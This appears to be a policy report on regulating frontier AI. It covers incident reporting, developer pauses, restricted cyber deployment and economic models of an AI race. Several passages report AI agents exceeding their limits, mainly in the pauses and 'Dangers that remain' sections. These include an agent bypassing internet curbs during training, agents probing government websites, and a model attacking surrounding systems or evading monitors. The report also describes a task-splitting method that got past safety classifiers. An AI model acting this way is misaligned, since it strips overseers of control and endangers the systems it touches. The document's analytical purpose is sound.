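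EU law only partly protects companies that report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the regulator can still impose a fine after investigating. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a safe harbor like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report incidents. As a weaker option, the AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

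American aviation adopted confidential reporting after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sends a report within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not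 qualify, and operators must report accidents separately to federal investigators.

An AI regulator could copy aviation's separation between the body that studies reports and the one that imposes penalties. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are only a few frontier developers and rivals could often guess which one had the incident. A company has much more to gain from a deliberate violation than a pilot does, so the waiver of penalties should exclude recklessness and repeated failures. The waiver should never prevent a regulator from ordering a dangerous model out of use, since a developer could otherwise keep the model in use by reporting the hazard.

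Aviation investigators also have many incidents to study, because airlines make so many flights that near misses greatly outnumber crashes. Frontier AI may not provide as many warnings.

### The pauses that followed

The incidents of 2026 led developers to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

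On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

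These decisions seem to contradict Tan's claim that warning shots do not stop a race. Because of the cancellation effect in Tan's model, a warning that makes the disaster look worse does not reduce either rival's wish to lead. A warning that makes safe AGI look less likely reduces it slightly. In the earlier example, if both rivals lowered their estimate of π from 0.9 to 0.8, the prize needed to make leading attractive would rise from $0.11 trillion to $0.125 trillion.

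But the prize needed for the leader to gain from deployment would rise much further, from $0.22 trillion to $0.375 trillion, so Tan's suicide region would widen. A warning shot could make everyone in the race see it as more dangerous while hardly reducing their desire to win.

The pauses are evidence against a strong version of this claim, because OpenAI gave up training time and apparently a planned release. However, Tan's model concerns one decisive deployment, and delaying work by a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the chance to build AGI first. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the August pause. Both leading companies slowed some of their work at about the same time, so each lost less of its competitive position than it would have by stopping alone.

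A short pause adds only a little safety knowledge. At the rates Gan assumes, two weeks of safety research would reduce the later hazard by about 4% if it used the usual 5% of computing power, or by about 10% if it used all of it. The companies could gain more by using the time to repair a specific fault that an incident had revealed, but a general rate of research does not account for that gain.

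These decisions were also voluntary. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when they were good enough.

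## Restricting deployment where failure would cost most

A developer can release a model but withhold the uses that could do the most damage. It can limit who may use the model, for example to security companies it has vetted. It can limit what the model does, so that it reviews code for everyone but refuses to write attack software. It can also limit where the model acts, keeping it away from the controls of power grids, weapons, payment systems and biological laboratories.

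Limits on users lower the exposure factor (u), because fewer people can get dangerous help. Limits on functions also lower u, and they reduce the loss (L) if they rule out the worst attacks.

Limits on where a model acts can lower either term. Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid and has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a blackout that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a month. If a human operator must approve every command and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, u falls to 0.1 and the expected loss falls to $10 million. If the system instead controls only a tenth of the grid, the chance of a failure stays the same but a blackout costs $10 billion, so the expected loss is also $10 million. With both limits, the expected loss is $1 million a month.

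Either limit could work less well than this. An operator who approves thousands of harmless commands may stop reading them. If copies of the same model run the other nine tenths of the grid, one shared fault could still black out the whole region.

Reducing the potential loss (L) also makes liability more effective. A firm with $50 billion in assets could pay half of a $100 billion loss but all of a $10 billion one, so its private share of the loss (b) rises from 50% to 100%. Vetting users does not have this effect, because it makes a catastrophe less likely without reducing the loss if one occurs.

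### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, two days before the release began.

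The evidence came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

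Outside testing gave a less alarming result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests on the browser and operating system because the company withheld the product names and attack details. Withholding them is reasonable while the flaws may remain unrepaired, but it means the designation depends largely on trusting OpenAI.

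Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits. OpenAI reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, whom it did not name in its announcement. Its next planned step was to extend them to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its program for vetted defenders.

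By the time OpenAI's help pages listed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, members of the lower tier, Blue, could still use it only with the same safeguards as the public. Only organizations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which covers authorized attempts to break into systems and the development of exploits, could use Astra with fewer refusals. The delay in loosening Blue's safeguards may have been wise, since OpenAI's published exploit results showed what Astra could do with Blue access.

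OpenAI also decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders approved the release. The public received only a summary of the report because the full version contained information that could help attackers.

The published refusal rates do not give the value of u, because they are averages over single requests and the danger comes from attackers who keep trying. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers, so the true chance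 could be much lower.

### One model under two names

Anthropic used a similar arrangement in June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced a public model and a version with some safeguards removed, which went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Later that month, the US export-control directive suspended access to both, according to Enterprise AI World, even though the public version had extra safeguards.

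In September, Anthropic released their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable, a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then decides whether to block the request. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. These classifiers intervened throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8.

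| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public cannot use | Exploit development and other advanced cyber work | Exploit development, penetration testing, searches for flaws in compiled programs, and life-science research |
| Who can use it | A small group of testers, then organizations in Daybreak Red | Vetted organizations, initially only in the US |
| Developer's rating of the cyber danger | Critical, the level above High | Tier 1, the lower of two tiers |
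| What outsiders tested | Cyber capabilities | Fable's safeguards, and Mythos's ability to do AI research |

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses. Anthropic still put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack or run large operations entirely on its own.

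OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models very different ratings but withheld much the same cyber functions. A regulator that based restrictions on each company's own rating might restrict one model and leave a comparable one unrestricted.

The biological evidence was less clear. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Experts found that it made mistakes only a specialist would catch and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic treated the model as able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but restricted its use in research biology anyway.

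Anthropic ran most of its tests itself and hired outside companies to attack Fable's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. METR had ten working days to study how well Mythos could do AI research, but did not try to verify that the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

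Trajectory Labs did find a way around part of the restriction. In ten cases, its testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually, such as asking for a repair and then for a test of that repair. OpenAI describes the same problem in its planning and notes that an attacker could spread the steps across several accounts and products. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time would miss an attack spread out this way.

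Limiting a model to a narrow function can also make wide access safer. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. This lets many more companies benefit from the restricted model without being able to ask it to write an attack.

### Legal limits on use

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. The act allows high-risk uses under conditions such as risk management and human oversight. These uses include AI that performs safety functions in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

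These conditions do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

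The high-risk rules deal with accidents better than attacks. A power company that relies on AI for safety will have to oversee it, but a criminal who uses the same model to attack the company will ignore the rules. The act also exempts military uses. The provider of a general-purpose system can't know every use in advance, so the act sensibly places the provider's legal duties on any company that turns the system to a high-risk purpose. That company knows where the system will be used.

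American limits on military AI are narrower. Congress declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy carries no penalty and does not bar AI from analyzing warnings of an attack, so a false alarm from an AI system could still influence the president.

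For other weapons, the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

Federal agencies have mostly offered advice, rather than binding rules, on AI in power, water and other critical infrastructure. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators.

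### Dangers that remain

Restricting customers does not reduce step hazard or limit what a model does during training and testing, when the Hugging Face attack took place. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model behind much of that attack, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI therefore treats misuse by customers and unauthorized actions by the model as separate dangers, and its framework requires safeguards against both before release. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting shortcuts. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is less reassuring if it is better at hiding bad behavior, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor than Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to.

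Theft of the weights can undo a restriction on deployment. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and Anthropic's classifiers run separately from the model, so a thief who copied Fable would also have Mythos. Suppose restrictions lower u to 0.2, but each month carries a 3% chance of a theft that would raise u to 1. Over a year, the chance of a theft is 31%, and u averages about 0.32. Publishing the weights raises u immediately and permanently.

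A rival can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, the rival uses thousands of fake accounts to collect the model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* warns that the rival could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has started to make such attacks harder by limiting how new API users can edit earlier parts of a conversation.

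People can also switch to another model. Suppose an unrestricted model would create a state hazard of 0.5% a month, while a model that anyone can download already creates 0.3%. Even a perfect restriction on the first model cannot bring u below 0.6, and this minimum rises as downloadable models improve.

Finally, nobody can list every dangerous use of a general-purpose model. A request for help with a pump controller might come from a student, a water company or someone planning to poison a city, and the developer usually sees only the text. The worst cases OpenAI describes include an attack that spreads by itself, the disruption of industrial controls and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars, all of which depend on skills that programmers also use for ordinary work.

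### The cost to defenders and researchers

Because most people who ask about cybersecurity have legitimate reasons, a filter can block far more defenders than criminals. Suppose a model receives 10 million such requests, 1,000 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. In this example, a reduction of that size would still leave about 40,000 legitimate requests blocked.

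These restrictions already hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Scientists have a similar problem with Fable, which redirects life-science research questions to Anthropic's Opus models.

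Developers have mainly responded with trusted access programs. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic has one verification program for cyber defenders and another for life scientists, which it developed with the US government. It was also adding roughly 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, its program for companies that protect critical software, according to SecurityWeek.

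The strongest argument for trusted access is that repairs outlast the restriction. If defenders use a restricted model to find and fix half the flaws it could exploit, attackers will have fewer targets even after they steal the model or get one as good. This works only if software companies write the repairs and their customers install them before attackers have such a model.

Each additional user is another account that someone could steal or misuse. If each of 150 organizations has a 0.1% chance a month of losing control of its access, there is a 14% chance that at least one will in a given month. With 3,000 organizations, the chance is 95%. A large program should therefore assume that some accounts are compromised, and monitor what trusted users do as well as check who they are.

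OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak Blue to verify their identity and use a physical security key. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. The limit on which systems they may test is hard to enforce because an attacker can claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

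Vetting also favors organizations the developer already knows. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and a hospital outside the United States could not get Mythos 5.1 at first, although criminals might attack it with a comparable model. Even approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. After an error it acknowledged as its own, OpenAI asked some Daybreak users to verify their identity again and warned that reapplying did not guarantee they would regain access.

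## How competition between developers changes what the instruments achieve

A developer that slows down for safety bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals share the benefit of lower risk and may take its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that prioritize speed. An instrument that would lead a developer without rivals to wait can therefore fail when a rival could overtake that developer.

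People seem to feel competitive pressure even in a simple game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players could develop a technology safely, or earn more and advance faster at the risk of a setback. Early momentum, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind led players to make unsafe choices, even without a taste for risk. The players bore this risk themselves, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on others.

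### Gan's race for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three developers. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses a share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the future value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps a business of the same size, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A developer that finishes a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

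Suppose one developer considers taking an extra month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. In return, safety knowledge has longer to grow, which lowers the cumulative hazard (H). But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this developer's models, so waiting alone achieves only a third of what all three could achieve by waiting together. It accepts the extra month only if

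V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is the fall in the hazard H if everyone waits another month, N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 50%, V has to be at least 8.25% for a developer to benefit from waiting alone. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, V has to be only 0.25%, because no developer lowers its odds of winning the prize by waiting and each gets the full reduction in hazard.

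| | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full hazard it creates for the industry | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

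The common rule in the table maximizes the developers' joint profits and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. Even so, developers who could bind one another would choose to take almost four times as long. A country worried about a foreign rival would probably not tolerate a near halt in research for that long, so the last row is more relevant to policy. The 30-month period in that row leaves a 47% risk, but Gan's learn-then-replay policy, with far more safety research, takes just as long and leaves a risk of only 2%.

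The share of the risk that comes from the prize depends on whether the calculation removes the contest before or after making each developer count all the hazard it creates. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first counts all its hazard, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the contest is no longer clearly the main cause.

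These results depend on several judgments besides the AI Futures Project's 75% and 18 months. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and picks the value of κ that produces this share. This method attributes to the contest any of that spending that discounting and shared hazard don't explain, and nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. Halving κ lowers the risk to 49%, and doubling κ raises it to 81%.

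If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits. Discounting and shared hazard alone would then push developers past the 50% share, so their racing could be explained without a contest. This is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5–10%. Gan argues that those surveys do not assume a full-speed race, which should be riskier than the future in general. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the contest effect very uncertain.

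Gan finds that if all three developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would take into account all the hazard its research added. Gan acknowledges that in practice publication comes late, leaves out private research and also helps foreign rivals. The result does not apply to publishing safety findings or test results, since these leave each developer's lead intact.

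### More safety effort with no limit on speed

Several of the six instruments increase safety effort but do not limit how fast developers go. Gan applies the model to a voluntary agreement of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's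 AI Strategy* (2026) says it has no formal enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews by then. None of these milestones concerns the speed of development.

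Gan models a requirement that every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, five times the usual share. If developers kept capability research at 50% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to about 46%. But because the lower danger means they lose less by moving fast, they would raise capability research to 75%, the most the requirement allows, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

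Developers also race faster if audits make safety research more productive instead of larger, and this cancels 26–34% of the improvement. Evaluation and disclosure rules that add to safety knowledge would therefore keep most of their benefit in this model, and a fall of 21 percentage points is well worth having. Gan's conclusion that the accord will not slow the race follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because developers' speed in the model depends only on the gain from speed. The 53.6% is not a forecast for the accord, which sets no minimum for safety research. The model also leaves out auditors who find a specific fault and get the company to repair it.

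A voluntary promise to slow down would do less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cut its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule achieves. If all three made the promise, each would gain by breaking it.

The accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and could in principle use those meetings to agree on a pace of research. But competitors that jointly delay their products risk antitrust action. Gan would treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting pace and safety agreements from antitrust law would be harmless.

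### When rivals can restrain each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that competing firms sometimes slow down without a regulator. In the model, two firms can each change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. Safety advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

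The two firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace. When pacing, a leader that is close enough to the safe level holds back until the other firm catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The hazard determines which of these strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20% a year, that its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Any lead over safety carries a constant hazard. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both go at full speed and by 5% if both slow to the speed of safety.

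| Hazard per year | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing adds 5 points of growth, which is more than the hazard takes away |
| 5–10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms do at least as well by pacing, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to keep racing |
| Above 10% | Pacing | A leader at the safe level gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races |

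A modest intervention could achieve the most in the middle range, where each firm needs only a credible reason to expect the other to slow down too. When the annual hazard is below 5%, reassurance doesn't help, because each firm would race even if the other slowed down. Firms ignore everyone else's losses, so they would accept a 4% annual chance of disaster that the public might find intolerable. The thresholds also rise with the money at stake. If profits responded ten times as strongly to capability, firms would race at any hazard below 50% a year.

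Faster safety progress helps more here than in Gan's model. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the thresholds in the example would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. Gan's developers have no safe level to stay below, so they respond to better safety partly by going faster.

Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a new model stays secret for a fixed time before deployment, so a firm can race and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 12% a year, pacing at a hazard of 5.5% survives a delay of up to about 17 months. At 5.2%, the limit is about seven months. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is at least 10%, but not even a short one if the hazard is below 5%.

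Secrecy is therefore most harmful when firms are nearly indifferent between racing and pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing itself encourages secrecy, so this openness may be hardest to get when it is most needed.

### Why Tan reaches a different conclusion

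In Tan's model, a worse disaster does not weaken either rival's wish to lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing. The results differ partly because Tan varies the size of the loss, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability per year.

More importantly, the two models differ in what a developer achieves by holding back. In Tan's race, developers make a single irreversible deployment for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and holding back protects nobody because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits for as long as they avoid disaster. The hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up. The leader can also speed up again at any time.

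Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit the present market better than Tan's, since companies release a series of models and several companies make money at once. Tan's assumptions fit a final step that would give one side lasting dominance, if such a step exists. A developer that believes it is near that step may race even if it is wrong. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on safety improving at no cost to the firms, and their model has no step hazard.

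### The six instruments in a race

| Instrument | Does it bind all rivals? | Does it reduce the gain from arriving first? | Can a developer escape by moving abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bond | Only those that have to post one | Yes, if an early release forfeits it | Yes, unless posting it is a condition of sale |
| Capital requirement | Only those under the same regulator | No, but it raises what a developer loses in a disaster | Yes, unless it covers foreign sellers and parent companies |
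| Staged licence | Every developer within the regulator's reach | Yes, if it holds all of them to one pace | For training and internal use, but not for sales |
| Mandatory evaluation | Every developer within the regulator's reach | No, but it can reveal hidden progress | Partly, because evaluators may lose access to work done abroad |
| Incident disclosure | Only those with a duty to report | No | Partly, because incidents abroad may go unreported |
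| Restricted deployment | Everyone who sells in the market | Partly, if the restricted uses are profitable | Not easily, though users may find foreign models to download |

A bond has to be large to matter in Gan's race. If a developer's expected payoff is $400 billion, a one-month head start improves its odds by enough to be worth 2.5% of that, or $10 billion. The $10 billion bond in the earlier examples would offset about a month's lead.

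Capital requirements could make developers account for the harm they might cause others, but they would not end the competition between developers. If they made each developer take into account all the hazard it creates for the industry, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 33%. Including losses to people outside the industry would lower it further.

A staged licence comes closest to a common rule, but only if it limits every developer's pace. If the regulator approves each developer separately, the first to qualify still gets the head start, so developers race for approval. That could be an improvement, because they would compete to produce convincing evidence of safety, but it would be a bad outcome if the tests were easy to game.

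Instruments that keep start-ups out may also slow the race between developers. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Competition and safety therefore conflict in this scenario, though it does not account for the higher prices or concentrated power that two dominant companies could bring.

Whether a developer can escape a rule by relocating depends on what the rule covers. Suppose compliance costs $3 billion a year. If the rule covers only training within the country, a developer gains by moving its training abroad whenever the move costs less than that. If the rule covers everyone who sells in the country, a developer can escape only by giving up that market, which it will not do if the market earns it more than $3 billion a year. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach. A government with a large enough market could also regulate models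 that a company uses only internally in other countries, by requiring any company that sells in its market to act safely everywhere.

That would not bind a foreign developer with no interest in the market. Opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to such rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead both towards a moratorium if the shared loss outweighs the winner's advantage. As with companies, each country would need to know that the other had stopped.

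## Why no single instrument is shown to dominate

One instrument dominates another if it works at least as well and costs no more in every plausible state of the world. A state of the world is one possible set of answers to unsettled questions, such as how much of the danger comes from using today's models and how much from training the next ones. Showing dominance requires evidence about every plausible state, because a single one in which the other instrument works better or costs less is enough to refute the claim.

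Even without proof that one instrument dominates, regulators can pick the one they expect to work best on average, but a regulator with different beliefs about the unsettled questions could reasonably pick another.

| Instrument | Term it changes | What the regulator must know | Main way it fails | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bond | The cost of breaking a rule, and through it Ḟ or u | What a violation is worth and how often inspectors would detect it | The violation is worth more than the bond | A reliable trigger, usually a test |
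| Capital requirement | b | The size and probability of the loss | The loss exceeds any capital a company could hold | Courts that can make the developer pay |
| Staged licence | Ḟ, and S if the licence requires safety research | How dangerous the next model will be | The regulator approves a dangerous model, or nobody uses the delay to learn | Good tests, and power over every rival |
| Mandatory evaluation | The estimate of λ | Which results are too dangerous | The test misses the danger | Someone with the power to act on the result |
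| Incident disclosure | The estimate of λ, and S | Which events count as incidents | Developers fail to notice or report, or the first incident is the catastrophe | Smaller incidents that come first, and someone to investigate them |
| Restricted deployment | u, and sometimes L | Which users and uses are dangerous | Theft, copying, or harm inside the company | Security and monitoring |

Ranking evaluation against licensing makes little sense, because without tests a regulator can only guess whether to grant a licence. Deployment limits and licences are easier to compare because both lower the hazard directly.

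### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, state hazard and step hazard together come to 2% a month for 12 months. Existing safety knowledge halves the total, so H is 0.12 without either instrument. The deployment limit cuts exposure to 40%. The licence allows only half the capability gain that developers would otherwise have made that year.

| Cumulative hazard (H) | State hazard 1.8%, step hazard 0.2% | State hazard 0.2%, step hazard 1.8% |
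|---|---|---|
| Neither instrument | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Deployment limit | 0.055 | 0.113 |
| Licence | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Both | 0.049 | 0.059 |

In the first column, the limit leaves a danger of 0.4 × 1.8% + 0.2% = 0.92% a month. Safety knowledge halves this to 0.46%, or 0.055 over the year. The limit more than halves H when most of the danger comes from use, but barely lowers it when most comes from development, and the licence does the opposite. Since the total danger is the same in both columns, a regulator that knew only the total could not rank the two instruments.

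With these settings, the limit is better if state hazard makes up more than about 45% of the total. Gan assumes 50%, which gives 0.084 for the limit and 0.09 for the licence. If the true share were 40%, the licence would be better.

In both columns, using both instruments gives a lower H than using either one alone. The combination still does not dominate, because developers and their customers would bear the cost of both.

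The example keeps state hazard constant, although a licence that limits capability should also make the models in use weaker and safer. But developers might make the rest of the capability gain the following year, and the step hazard would then return unless they had learned something in the meantime. The example also ignores the cost of each instrument, competition between developers, the theft of model weights, and the possibility that developers would use computing power freed by a deployment limit to train faster.

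### Prices and quantities

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem since 1974, when Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control an activity whose costs the regulator does not know exactly. The regulator can set a price, such as a tax, and let firms respond, or it can fix the quantity directly. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) restates the rule that a price is better if the marginal benefit changes more slowly than the marginal cost, and a quantity is better if it changes faster.

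Suppose a regulator believes that the tenth unit of safety testing costs $100 million and brings $100 million in benefits, so it wants developers to do ten units. It can require ten units or charge developers $100 million for each unit they skip. Suppose also that each unit costs $10 million more than the regulator thinks.

| | Benefit falls by $20 million per unit, cost rises by $5 million | Benefit falls by $5 million per unit, cost rises by $20 million |
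|---|---|---|
| Best amount of testing | 9.6 units | 9.6 units |
| Amount under the charge | 8 units | 9.5 units |
| Amount under the requirement | 10 units | 10 units |
| Loss to society from the charge | $32 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss to society from the requirement | $2 million | $2 million |

In the first column, a small error about cost leads developers to skip two valuable units under the charge. In the second column, developers barely respond to the error, so the charge comes closer to the best amount.

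Licences and deployment limits work like quantity controls, while risk-based capital requirements and insurance premiums work more like prices. Weitzman's rule favours a limit if danger jumps once models pass some level of capability, because staying below that level then brings a steep benefit, but a charge could be better if danger grows gradually. Nobody has measured the slope of either the marginal benefits or the marginal costs of reducing risk from frontier AI.

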